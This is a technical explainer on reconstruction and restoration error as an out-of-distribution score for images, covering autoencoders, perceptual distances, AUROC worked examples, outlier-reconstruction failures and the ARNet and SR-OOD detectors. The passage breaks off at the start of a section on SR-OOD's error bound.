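# Reconstruction error from image restoration as an out-of-distribution score, and whether harder restoration tasks teach semantics

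## What does it mean to score novelty by restoration error?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. Inputs from the training source are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). Detection is needed because most models return an answer for any input, even when their training provides no basis for one, which is dangerous in medical imaging or autonomous driving. One family of OOD detectors damages an image, restores it with a neural network, and uses the distance between the restoration and the original to measure how unfamiliar the image is.

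Suppose a network trained only to fill in missing parts of face photographs is given a photograph of a fire hydrant with the middle blacked out. Because its training favoured outputs that look like faces, it may fill the gap with skin and something like a nose. The large error would then mark the hydrant as unfamiliar, whereas a face with the same hole would be restored more or less correctly. *SR-OOD* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar illustration, with faces as the familiar images and numbers, apples and horses as the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar images are restored as faces that keep roughly the colours of the input. However, a network given the hydrant might simply continue the red paint inward from the edge of the hole. That would be a decent repair, so the error would be small and the detector would miss the hydrant.

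### The task and the formula

The developer of such a detector has unlabeled ID images and no OOD images. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) calls this setting fully unsupervised. But *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) calls training only on normal samples "semi-supervised", and notes that older work often called it one-class classification. The detector gives each test image an OOD score, which should be higher when the image looks less like the training data, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. It can raise a false alarm on an ID image or miss an OOD image. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

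In principle, the best score is the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which is how probable the image is under the OOD source divided by how probable it is under the ID source. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result that Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) recall in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, no other score misses fewer OOD images at the same false-alarm rate. But a developer with only ID images doesn't know the numerator and needs a substitute. Restoration error is one substitute, and it works only if ID images are restored more accurately than OOD images. Bouman and Heskes prove that this assumption can fail for simple autoencoders.

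The general form of the score is

$$S(x) = d\big(R(T(x)),\, x\big).$$

Here $x$ is the image and $T$ is the degradation, an operation that removes information. It may black out a rectangle, shrink the image, drop its colour, rotate it or add noise. $R$ is the restorer, a network that estimates the original image from the degraded one, and $d$ is a distance between two images. Training adjusts $R$ to reduce the average distance between $R(T(x))$ and $x$ over the ID images. It needs no labels, because the target is the original image. Training and scoring can use different distances. For example, Sun and colleagues train on a weighted sum of two distances and score with only one of them.

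If $T$ leaves the image unchanged, the score becomes $S(x) = d(R(x), x)$. This is plain reconstruction, in which the network sees the whole image and has to reproduce it. The identity map, which returns its input unchanged, is a trivial solution. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) points out that, without further restrictions, this map solves the training problem optimally even though nothing is learned from the data. It would be useless as a detector because every image, including those of hydrants, would score zero.

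Copying the input no longer works when the degradation destroys information, because a copy of the damaged image is still damaged. The restorer has to fill in what is missing, and it can only do so using regularities that the training images share. But many different originals can produce the same degraded image, so even ID images are no longer restored exactly, and the detector must distinguish their errors from those on OOD images.

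### Autoencoders and distances

The usual way to keep a reconstruction network from copying its input is to make it an autoencoder. Its encoder turns the image into a code, a list of numbers usually much shorter than the list of pixels, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. Since the code is too short to hold an arbitrary image, training has to find a compression that works for the training images in particular. This relies on what Ruff and colleagues call the manifold assumption, that natural images of one kind fill only a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible pixel arrangements. The code can act as coordinates on that surface. An image off the surface then has no accurate code, so its reconstruction error is high. Restorers often have the same encoder-decoder shape but take a degraded image as input.

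Pixel error is the simplest choice for $d$. It compares two images position by position and adds up the absolute differences (L1) or the squared differences (L2). For a three-pixel image with brightness values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, restored as 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the L1 error is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.3 and the L2 error is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.05. Many papers divide the L2 error by the number of pixels and report the mean squared error. Because pixel error treats each position separately, it can differ from how people see the change. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) gives the well-known example of blurring, which changes an image greatly to the eye but only slightly in L2.

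Their alternative, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), compares the images inside a second network. Both images pass through a network that somebody has already trained for another purpose, typically classifying photographs. At each layer $l$ the network produces a grid of feature vectors, one for each of $N_l$ positions. LPIPS rescales each vector to unit length, weights its components, and averages the squared differences over the grid before summing over layers:

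$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(a, b) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{p=1}^{N_l} \big\| w_l \odot \big(u_{l,p}(a) - u_{l,p}(b)\big) \big\|^2 .$$

Here $u_{l,p}(a)$ is the rescaled vector that image $a$ produces at position $p$ of layer $l$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. The weights $w_l$ come from human judgments. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgments, most of them from a task in which people saw a small image patch with two distorted versions and chose the closer one. Before this calibration, three standard classification networks already matched human judgments 67 to 69 percent of the time on average. L2 matched them 63 percent of the time, and people agreed with one another 74 percent of the time.

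A detector that scores with LPIPS draws on more than its own unlabelled ID images, because the pretrained network in LPIPS has usually been trained on a large labelled collection of photographs. LPIPS is also calibrated to measure local appearance, since Zhang and colleagues used small patches partly to keep high-level content from influencing people's choices. A low LPIPS distance therefore doesn't guarantee that two images depict the same thing.

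### Appearance, content and the recurring datasets

Low-level features are local properties of an image, such as colour, edges, smoothness and texture. Semantics is what the image depicts, including the kind of object and the arrangement of its parts. Images can have similar low-level features but different semantics. Ruff and colleagues give an example in which cats are the normal class and a white cat may look more like a dog, pixel for pixel, than like other cats. A detector that uses only low-level features would have trouble identifying that dog as an anomaly.

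Most experiments in this literature draw on the same few public collections:

- **CIFAR-10** holds 60,000 colour photographs, only 32 by 32 pixels in size, in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- **CIFAR-100** has the same size and format but 100 narrower classes, among them flowers, furniture and fish.
- **SVHN** (Street View House Numbers) consists of small colour crops of digits from photographs of buildings. The crops tend to be smooth, with few colours and little fine texture.
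- **CelebA** contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, aligned so that eyes and mouth fall in nearly the same place each time.
- **MNIST** contains 70,000 handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels each.

Differences in smoothness and layout matter as much as differences in subject. SVHN shows different subjects from CIFAR-10, but its images are also plainer, and plain images are easy to restore.

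### Measuring a detector by hand

The standard metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD images that the detector catches against the share of ID images it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. Paplhám and colleagues explain the area more intuitively as the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image scores higher than a randomly chosen ID image, with ties counting one half.

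Suppose three ID images score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and three OOD images score 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60. The AUROC is the fraction of the nine possible pairs of an OOD and an ID image in which the OOD image scores higher. The scores 0.50 and 0.60 each exceed all three ID scores, which gives six such pairs, and 0.30 exceeds 0.10 and 0.20, which gives two more. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, which papers often write as 89 percent. No threshold separates the two groups completely. At 0.45 the detector raises no false alarms but misses one OOD image, and at 0.25 it catches all three OOD images but raises one false alarm.

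A score that ignores the image gets an AUROC of 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector does worse than chance because it usually ranks a familiar image as stranger than an OOD one. If the two groups in the example swap scores, the detector ranks only one pair in nine correctly, and the AUROC falls to 0.11. Such a score still carries information, and reversing its sign would raise the AUROC to 0.89. But knowing to reverse it requires OOD examples, which the task does not provide, and a reversal that suits one OOD source may ruin detection of the next.

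Javid and colleagues call a score inverted when its average is lower for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. An inverted score usually has an AUROC below 0.5, but a single badly restored ID image can raise the ID average enough to create an exception. For example, if the ID scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and three OOD scores are all 0.3, the OOD average is lower (0.3 against 0.4), but the OOD score is higher in six of the nine ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

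AUROC also does not determine where to set the threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, therefore also reports FPR@95, the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95 percent of the positives. A detector can have a good AUROC and still raise too many false alarms at that threshold to be useful in practice.

### Three kinds of test

An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing the test that produced it. In a dataset-pair test, one whole dataset is ID and another is OOD, for example CelebA against SVHN. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift, where new categories appear, as independent of covariate shift, where the categories stay the same but something else changes, such as day to night. A dataset-pair test usually combines both shifts, so a detector can score well using only colour and smoothness.

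A one-class test uses a single dataset. The developer trains the detector on one class of CIFAR-10, such as horses, and treats the other nine as anomalies, usually repeating this for every class and averaging the results. The normal and anomalous images therefore share the same camera, resolution and format. Training on one class also makes the training set much smaller and narrower, which changes the difficulty of the test for reasons unrelated to the detector.

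In a near-OOD test, the OOD data shares its style and low-level features with the ID data and differs mainly in what the images show. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is the common example. *MultiOOD* (2024) builds near-OOD tests by splitting the categories of one dataset into a familiar and an unfamiliar half, and describes them as harder than tests across datasets. Near-OOD tests are the most informative for claims about semantics because they remove much of the difference in style that a detector could otherwise use.

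The gap between tests is large even for one and the same method. Javid and colleagues report AUROCs for DDPM-OOD, a 2023 detector that restores noisy images:

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | AUROC of DDPM-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.992 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.642 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 |

Swapping which of CelebA and CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset lowers detection performance by 28 points. A result of 0.95 on one pair of datasets therefore can't be compared with 0.70 on another, and neither can be compared with a one-class average.

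### From reconstruction to restoration

The idea is older than deep learning. Autoencoders date from the 1980s, and researchers soon used them to detect anomalies. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020), a survey, credits the replicator neural network of the early 2000s as the first detector based on reconstruction, though Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck had published an autoencoder for novelty detection in 1995. In *Anomaly Detection Using Autoencoders with Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2014), Sakurada and Yairi applied the method to simulated data and spacecraft telemetry. Their autoencoders detected subtle anomalies that principal component analysis, the standard linear compression method, missed. Accuracy rose further with denoising autoencoders, which already perform a restoration task, with added noise as $T$, because they are trained to recover a clean input from a noisy one.

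Later detectors damaged the images more heavily. Sun and colleagues black out parts of the image or shrink it, and detectors built on diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise) can start from an image almost hidden by noise. Besides blocking the identity map, heavier damage might teach the network semantics. Sun and colleagues hypothesize that reconstruction makes a network concentrate on low-level features, and that a harder task makes it learn more of the semantics. They cite earlier work in which networks trained on hard puzzles, such as filling in large holes or reassembling shuffled pieces, later did better at other visual tasks. They also concede that "semantics" may not be well defined in their work.

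This leaves two questions. The first is whether OOD images get larger restoration errors than ID images, and if so, on which tests and with which $T$ and $d$. The second is whether a harder $T$ makes $R$ learn semantics. Sun and colleagues count better detection as evidence of better understanding, but a face restorer could flag every house number in SVHN because it restores their colours wrongly, without having learned anything about what a face is.

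## Why can a model reconstruct images unlike anything it was trained on?

Training an autoencoder lowers its average reconstruction error on ID images. That average includes no OOD images, so nothing in training keeps their error high. The network can therefore reconstruct OOD images as well as ID images, or better. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) call this outlier reconstruction in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*.

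Yoon and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.175 against SVHN. Against images of a single uniform grey, the AUROC was 0.006, which means the grey images nearly always had smaller errors than CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. But reconstruction error separated random noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly, so the network wasn't just copying its input.

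More training can make detection worse. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) trained a small autoencoder on simulated jets (sprays of particles) from top quarks, using eight numbers per jet, and tested it on jets that a hypothetical kind of dark matter would produce. The AUROC rose early in training, then fell back to about 0.5 as the error on the top-quark jets reached its minimum.

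### The linear proof

For linear models, Bouman and Heskes prove that the error can be exactly zero arbitrarily far from the data. Their proof starts with principal component analysis, which finds the $d$ perpendicular directions along which the training data vary most. Let these directions, each of unit length, be the columns of a matrix $V_d$. An input $x$, written as a row of numbers, has the code $xV_d$ and the reconstruction $xV_dV_d^\top$. Now take any point $a = cV_d^\top$, where $c$ is an arbitrary list of $d$ numbers. These points make up the flat subspace that the learned directions span. Because $V_d^\top V_d$ is the identity matrix,

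$$a V_d V_d^\top = c\,V_d^\top V_d\,V_d^\top = c\,V_d^\top = a .$$

The reconstruction equals the input, and nothing limits the size of $c$. An input within the subspace can therefore be arbitrarily far from every training point and still be reconstructed without error. A fully trained linear autoencoder behaves the same way, because its encoder is $V_dC$ for some invertible matrix $C$ and its decoder is $C^{-1}V_d^\top$, so $C$ cancels.

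Suppose each input has two numbers and the training points are (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). The model learns one direction, the diagonal, and reconstructs an input by replacing both numbers with their average. The point (100,100) comes back unchanged, with an error of zero. The point (2,3) comes back as (2.5, 2.5), with a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Because the error measures only distance from the diagonal, the detector ranks (2,3), which is close to the training data, as more unusual than (100,100), which is far from it.

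Pixel values have a fixed range, so no image can be as far from the training data as (100,100) is in this example. The subspace can still contain many images that look nothing like the training set.

### From linear models to real networks

Most image networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. On the diagonal data, a ReLU autoencoder can fit the training points perfectly by keeping its unit active for all of them. The unit stays active further up the diagonal, so (100,100) again has zero error.

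A larger ReLU network acts as one linear map plus a constant for each combination of active and inactive units. Bouman and Heskes reason that beyond the edge of the data there may be directions in which no more units switch on or off, so the same linear map continues to apply. This is an intuition, not a general proof, and the error may eventually rise farther out if the encoder and decoder match poorly, but their small experiments are consistent with it. After training on 100 points from a two-dimensional bell curve, a ReLU autoencoder with a one-number code reconstructed points almost perfectly in a region well outside the data. With two clusters of training points, another such region appeared between them. Sigmoid units curb the extrapolation because they level off for large inputs, but a sigmoid network still had unexpectedly low errors between two clusters, and deep sigmoid networks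 are harder to train.

Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded points across the code space into images and passed each image through the network again. One region outside the training codes produced an image that had some features of the training digits but resembled none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal digit was 8.47. (These must be sums over the pixels, because pixel values between 0 and 1 cannot give a mean squared error above 1.) An autoencoder trained on 0 and 1 reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while its lowest error on a real digit was 1.61.

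Part of the gap comes from how Bouman and Heskes made these images. The decoder generated each one from two numbers, so a two-number code would lose little of it, whereas every real digit has quirks of handwriting. The experiment proves that some non-digits are reconstructed well, but not that images from another natural source often would be. Bouman and Heskes also report that the failure varied with the random seed and the choice of digits. In some runs, the low-error regions vanished after one epoch (a pass through the training data) and reappeared after the next. A developer without OOD images has no sure way to know whether a given network has this problem.

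Some reconstruction beyond the training data is desirable. In the network trained on the digits 0 and 1, another low-error region with little data in it decoded to a 1 drawn at an unusual slant, which a user would want the detector to accept.

### Is the network copying its input?

Researchers disagree about why these failures happen. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) attributes them to an "identical shortcut", in which the network drifts towards the identity map. In its experiments, each network learned to reconstruct features from a pretrained classifier, rather than pixels, for 15 categories of industrial products at once. As training went on, the error kept falling, while the AUROC for defects peaked and then dropped sharply. The paper explains this with a one-layer network $y = xw + b$, which becomes the identity map when $w$ is the identity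 matrix and $b$ is zero.

When they trained a separate network for each category, detection kept improving as the error fell. They concluded that varied training data make the problem worse, because copying becomes easier than learning many kinds of object. *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) attributes this shortcut to the model itself, because a plain autoencoder on toy data showed it with one class as well as with several.

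Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, call the shortcut explanation erroneous. They consider an autoencoder whose encoder uses a linear layer to compress $D$ features into $d$ numbers, and whose decoder uses another to expand them again. It could copy every input perfectly only if the product of the two weight matrices were the $D \times D$ identity. They show that this is impossible if $d < D/2$ by counting equations and unknowns. Standard linear algebra rules it out for any $d < D$, because the product has rank at most $d$.

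The two sides are partly talking about different networks. The one-layer example of You and colleagues has as many outputs as inputs, so it has no narrow code. The proof by Cai and colleagues rules out only networks that copy every possible input. A network can fail to copy most inputs and still reproduce the OOD images that matter for detection, and Cai and colleagues concede that their autoencoders reconstructed some abnormal regions.

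Cai and colleagues' remedy is to shrink the code until it holds only the information in normal images. On the RSNA chest X-rays, the AUROC rose from 0.605 with a 128-number code to 0.729 with four numbers, then fell to 0.665 with one. On brain tumour scans, the best size was 32 numbers, and a one-number code gave an AUROC of 0.366. The best size therefore depends on the data, and they identified it from test results. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of medical detectors, describes choosing the size without such results as an unsolved problem.

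A small code also doesn't guarantee that a model will reconstruct unfamiliar images poorly. Bouman and Heskes found their non-digits with a code of only two numbers, and they take this as proof that copying was not the cause. The CMS Collaboration tried codes of two to six numbers for its jets, and the AUROC stayed near 0.5 throughout. Copying therefore can't be the general explanation, though it may well explain what happens in wide networks, and *BoRAD* (2026) still lists near-identity mapping as a key challenge when one model covers many classes.

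### Shared parts and small activations

Another explanation is that ID and OOD images have similar low-level features. Bouman and Heskes credit this explanation to Havtorn and colleagues (2021), who studied variational autoencoders, a probabilistic version of the autoencoder. A network that has learned to draw edges and smooth patches for one kind of image can reuse them for another. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, also suspect that shared local edges are a cause, along with decoders that are too powerful.

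Yoon and colleagues tested this idea on MNIST with images assembled from familiar parts. They first blanked out the top or bottom half of each digit. A plain autoencoder trained on whole digits detected these images with an AUROC of only 0.523. When they joined the top of one digit to the bottom of a different one, the AUROC was 0.761. The network could rebuild each part, and its reconstruction error did not penalize impossible combinations of parts.

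They also trained on nine digits and used the remaining one as OOD, which keeps the style of the images constant. The AUROC averaged 0.677 over the ten digits, but it was 0.819 for 0, 0.537 for 9 and 0.131 for 1. Yoon and colleagues point out that a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9. These results support the shared-parts explanation more directly than any other evidence in the dispute. They are also evidence against the idea that reconstruction teaches a network which arrangements of strokes are digits.

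Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offers an explanation based on the size of the numbers in the input. Within one pattern of active units, a ReLU autoencoder computes $\Gamma x + B$, where $\Gamma$ is a matrix and $B$ a constant vector. Its error then obeys

$$\|x - (\Gamma x + B)\| \le \|I - \Gamma\|\,\|x\| + \|B\| .$$

An input with small values has a low maximum reconstruction error. In the extreme case, a network without constant terms perfectly reconstructs an all-black image, whose pixels are all zero. In Zhou's method, which reconstructs a classifier's features, OOD images tend to produce smaller feature vectors than ID images.

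This is a good reason to distrust raw distances between features, but it explains less about pixels. The inequality sets only an upper limit on the error. The uniform images of Yoon and colleagues also covered the whole range from black to white. If small pixel values were the cause, the near-white squares should have had large errors, and the AUROC could hardly have been as low as 0.006. The squares are all plain, whatever their brightness. The CMS Collaboration uses the term "complexity bias" for the reconstruction of outliers that are simpler than the training data.

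### Likelihood fails in a similar way

A probability model seems to avoid this problem. Its density must integrate to one over all possible images, so giving more probability to one region leaves less for others, a constraint that an autoencoder doesn't have. Researchers therefore expected a generative model trained on ID images to give OOD images low likelihoods. In terms of the ideal score $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, this approach estimates the denominator and treats the numerator as constant.

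In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a model can assign higher likelihood to images from a different dataset than to new images from the dataset it was trained on. They trained Glow, which computes exact likelihoods through a chain of invertible steps, on CIFAR-10. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, while images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the gap is about 3,300 bits. Images of a single uniform colour were more likely still, at 0.589.

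Averaging five Glow models did not help. The problem also appeared in variational autoencoders and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. But it did not occur in reverse, since a Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images.

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10: its pixel values have roughly the same mean but vary less. As a one-dimensional example, suppose the ID data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD data follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The OOD points cluster around 0, where the ID density is highest, so their average log-likelihood under a perfect model of the ID data is higher by 0.375. For images, the argument relies on an approximation and a restricted version of Glow, but pulling an image's pixels towards mid-grey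 did raise its likelihood, which supports the explanation.

Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that these models capture low-level statistics more than semantics, and they warned against using raw likelihoods to recognise unfamiliar inputs. They also pointed out that the same kinds of model could detect OOD images with other metrics. This helped to turn researchers towards alternative scores, and by 2021 Yoon and colleagues could describe likelihood as having a poor reputation for the task. But switching to reconstruction error does not by itself solve the problem. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, Yoon and colleagues report these AUROCs:

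| Model | Uniform grey | SVHN | CelebA | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.006 | 0.175 | 0.655 | 1.0 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.001 | 0.175 | 0.669 | 1.0 |
| Glow (likelihood) | 0.384 | 0.260 | 0.419 | 1.0 |
| PixelCNN++ (likelihood) | 0.000 | 0.074 | 0.639 | 1.0 |
| Normalised autoencoder | 0.963 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 1.0 |

Learning to remove noise gained the denoising autoencoder nothing against SVHN.

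### Repairs and what they cost

Gong and colleagues still use reconstruction but add a memory between the encoder and the decoder. The memory holds a fixed number of vectors, 100 for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10, which become typical codes of normal images during training. For a new image, the memory module compares the encoder's code with every stored vector and turns the similarities into weights. It sets the small weights to zero and sends the weighted sum of the remaining vectors to the decoder. Because the decoder never receives the image's own code, its reconstruction of an OOD image should look normal and therefore have a large error.

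But normal images also lose whatever the memory doesn't hold. Bouman and Heskes call the loss of reconstruction ability severe and the added complexity substantial. In tests by Cai and colleagues with 16-number codes, adding the memory raised the AUROC on the RSNA chest X-rays from 0.675 to 0.696 but lowered it on one set of brain scans from 0.826 to 0.639. Shrinking the plain autoencoder's code to four numbers instead raised the X-ray AUROC to 0.729.

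A cheaper repair is to check the code as well as the image. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, add a measure of how far a code $z$ lies from the training codes:

$$M(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the training codes and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, so a given deviation from the mean adds more to the distance in directions where the training codes vary little. In the diagonal example, the training codes are about 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2, while (100,100) has a code of about 141, so its distance would be much larger than theirs.

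Denouden and colleagues report that adding this distance to the error often improves detection. It can't help when an OOD image has both a low error and an ordinary code. The blend of 0 and 1 is probably such a case, since its code lies where the two classes meet. Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that distances in the code space are not always reliable. The developer also has to weight the distance relative to the error without OOD images as a guide.

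The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues changes the training itself. It turns the reconstruction error $\ell(x)$ into a probability density,

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-\ell(x)/T}}{\Omega},$$

where $T$ is a constant and $\Omega$ is the total of the numerator over all possible images. Low error now means high probability, and the total probability must be one. To make the training images as likely as possible, each update lowers the error on them and raises it on images sampled from the model's own density. The sampler starts from a random code, moves towards codes whose decoded images the network reconstructs well, and then adjusts the resulting image in small noisy steps that tend to lower its error. If the network reconstructs grey squares well, grey squares should turn up in the sample, and the next update makes their reconstruction worse.

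With normalisation, the autoencoder's AUROC against SVHN rises from 0.175 to 0.920, and its average over held-out digits rises from 0.677 to 0.955. Because a normalised autoencoder is itself a likelihood model, Yoon and colleagues argue that Glow and PixelCNN fail because of their built-in tendencies rather than likelihood as such. In the normalised autoencoder, the decoder can usually produce simple images, so the sampler finds them and training suppresses them.

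At test time the detector is as fast as a plain autoencoder, but training is slow and very sensitive to the choice of sampler. Each update takes dozens of sampling steps, and one epoch on the small MNIST images took ten minutes on a V100 graphics processor. With two standard samplers, the average on held-out digits was about 0.68, no better than a plain autoencoder. Yoon and colleagues also tuned the settings of all their models on a separate OOD dataset, which a developer with only ID images would not have.

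When the CMS Collaboration trained normalised autoencoders on its jets, training diverged. Once the error on the training data had stopped falling, the network could still improve its objective by raising the error on the sampled jets without limit. A modified objective prevented this, but detection still got worse after long training, and it was not possible to tell from the objective when this happened.

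The researchers therefore trained directly on the Wasserstein distance between sampled and real jets, which is the least average movement needed to turn one set into the other. Detection was best when this distance was lowest, so they could decide when to stop training without any examples of anomalies. The method worked even when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so it did not depend on a narrow code. However, training can be up to ten times slower than for an ordinary normalised autoencoder, and each jet has only eight numbers, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

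## How do detectors that erase part of an image and restore it work?

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Attribute Restoration Framework for Anomaly Detection*, suspect that autoencoders learn little about what images show because the input and the target contain the same information, so the network can just compress the image. They therefore erase some information from the input, so that copying it no longer reproduces the target.

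For this kind of detector to work, the erased information has to be hard to infer from what remains, and the rule learned from ID images has to give wrong answers on OOD images. Suppose the ID images are photographs of strawberries and the degradation removes their colour. A restorer can learn to paint the fruit red and the leaves green. If it also paints other fruit red, the error will be large for a blueberry but small for a raspberry, so the detector will miss the raspberry. Erasing a single pixel would not let the detector catch even the blueberry, because the average of the surrounding pixels is a good guess in almost any image. Ye and colleagues think denoising autoencoders fall short of the first requirement, because noise is so local that removing it takes little knowledge of what the image shows.

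### ARNet: restoring colour and orientation

Ye and colleagues built the Attribute Restoration Network (ARNet), which erases colour and orientation. They set three conditions for a useful attribute:

- The ID images share the attribute, and it is connected to what they show. Cars, for example, have their wheels at the bottom.
- In OOD images the attribute is different, or it goes with different content.
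- A simple operation can erase it, without extra data or labels.

A developer without OOD images can't check the second condition, but Ye and colleagues argue that it usually holds. A cat and a car may both be yellow, but a network trained on cats has learned to infer the yellow from cat features, which the car lacks. This argument is plausible for cats and cars, though less so for near-OOD images. As a precaution, Ye and colleagues erase two attributes, since one may work where the other doesn't.

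In training, ARNet averages the three colour channels of an ID image and rotates the result by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, chosen at random. An encoder-decoder network learns to restore the upright colour original by minimising the squared L2 distance between its output and that original. For greyscale datasets such as MNIST, rotation is the only degradation. The network has skip connections, which carry features from encoder layers straight to decoder layers. In a plain autoencoder, these would make it easier to copy the input, but copying does not solve ARNet's task because the input has lost its colour and may be rotated.

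At test time ARNet restores the image from all four rotations and measures each error in L1, a combination of distances that did best in the tests of Ye and colleagues. The score is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{\|R(T_k(x)) - x\|_1}{m_k},$$

where $T_k$ greys the image and applies the $k$-th rotation, and $m_k$ is the mean error of the ID training images under $T_k$. Without the division, a rotation that is hard to undo for every image would dominate the average. Suppose the mean training errors are 100, 200, 200 and 200, and a test image has errors of 150, 220, 240 and 260. The ratios are 1.5, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and the score is their average, 1.275. The training images average exactly 1, so this image is restored about 28 percent worse than they are.

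Ye and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a network trained only on the digit 6, which learns to turn every rotated 6 upright. An upside-down 9 looks like an upright 6, so the network outputs one. The target is an upright 9, so the error is large. When they plotted the network's codes, the digits fell into four clusters, one for each orientation of a 6, and the upside-down 9s were in the same cluster as the upright 6s.

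The ARNet paper presents this as evidence that the network extracts semantic features. But the detector catches the 9 because its codes don't distinguish a 9 from a rotated 6. The network has learned which way up a 6 goes, which is a fact about how its parts are arranged, but it hasn't learned that a 9 is a different digit.

Removing information from an image doesn't always improve detection. Ye and colleagues halved the resolution of CIFAR-10 images as an example of a badly chosen degradation. They report an average AUROC of 0.588 in one-class tests (though the ten class results average 0.578), compared with 0.593 for a plain autoencoder. They argue that the network learns to interpolate between neighbouring pixels, which works on any image, so ARNet degenerates into a plain autoencoder. The results for individual classes don't quite fit this explanation, because halving the resolution changed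 which images the detector scored as anomalous. It raised the AUROC for airplanes from 0.571 to 0.728 and lowered it for trucks from 0.486 to 0.319.

### SR-OOD: restoring through an image generator

SR-OOD, the detector of Sun and colleagues, uses two degradations, downsampling and blacking out a rectangle. Sun and colleagues start from three hypotheses. The first is that a well-trained decoder captures the features its training images share, so a decoder trained on faces produces faces. The second is that it does so to some extent even when the code comes from an OOD image. The third is that plain reconstruction favours low-level features because it pushes the network towards the identity map.

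The hypotheses about the decoder would be enough to explain why a model reconstructs OOD images poorly, whether or not the images are degraded first. Only the hypothesis about reconstruction gives a reason to expect a harder task to improve detection.

The restorer is an existing network called pixel2style2pixel. Its decoder is the generator of StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN's generator learns by producing images that a second network is trained to distinguish from real ones. The encoder of pixel2style2pixel learns to translate an input image into StyleGAN's code, which has separate parts that act at different resolutions of the image. In their analysis, Sun and colleagues treat the generator as pretrained and fixed, so only the encoder adapts to the damaged images.

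Each training step draws a degradation at random from a set of one type. For super-resolution, the set contains bicubic downsampling (a standard smooth way of shrinking an image) by various factors. For inpainting, it contains black rectangles of various sizes and positions. The restorer processes the damaged image, and training reduces the loss

$$\|R(T(x)) - x\|_2^2 + 0.8 \cdot \mathrm{LPIPS}\big(R(T(x)),\, x\big).$$

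At test time, SR-OOD applies one fixed degradation and uses only the LPIPS distance as the score. Sun and colleagues choose this degradation by its AUROC on a separate validation set, which must include OOD images. But the position of the black rectangle needs no tuning, since shifting it by up to eight pixels from the centre changed the AUROC by less than 0.005 on each of four OOD datasets.

SR-OOD also uses style mixing, which replaces some parts of an image's code with the corresponding parts of the average code. This pulls the restoration towards a typical ID image. Sun and colleagues reason that the codes of ID images are closer to the average and so change less. For example, if the average code is (0, 0), replacing the second number moves an ID code of (0.2, 0.3) by 0.3 and an OOD code of (0.2, 3) by 3. Style mixing would not help detect an OOD image whose code resembles those of ID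 images, and neither would the Mahalanobis distance of Denouden and colleagues.

### Does the error bound support SR-OOD?

Sun and colleagues justify the degradation and style mixing with an upper bound on the error:

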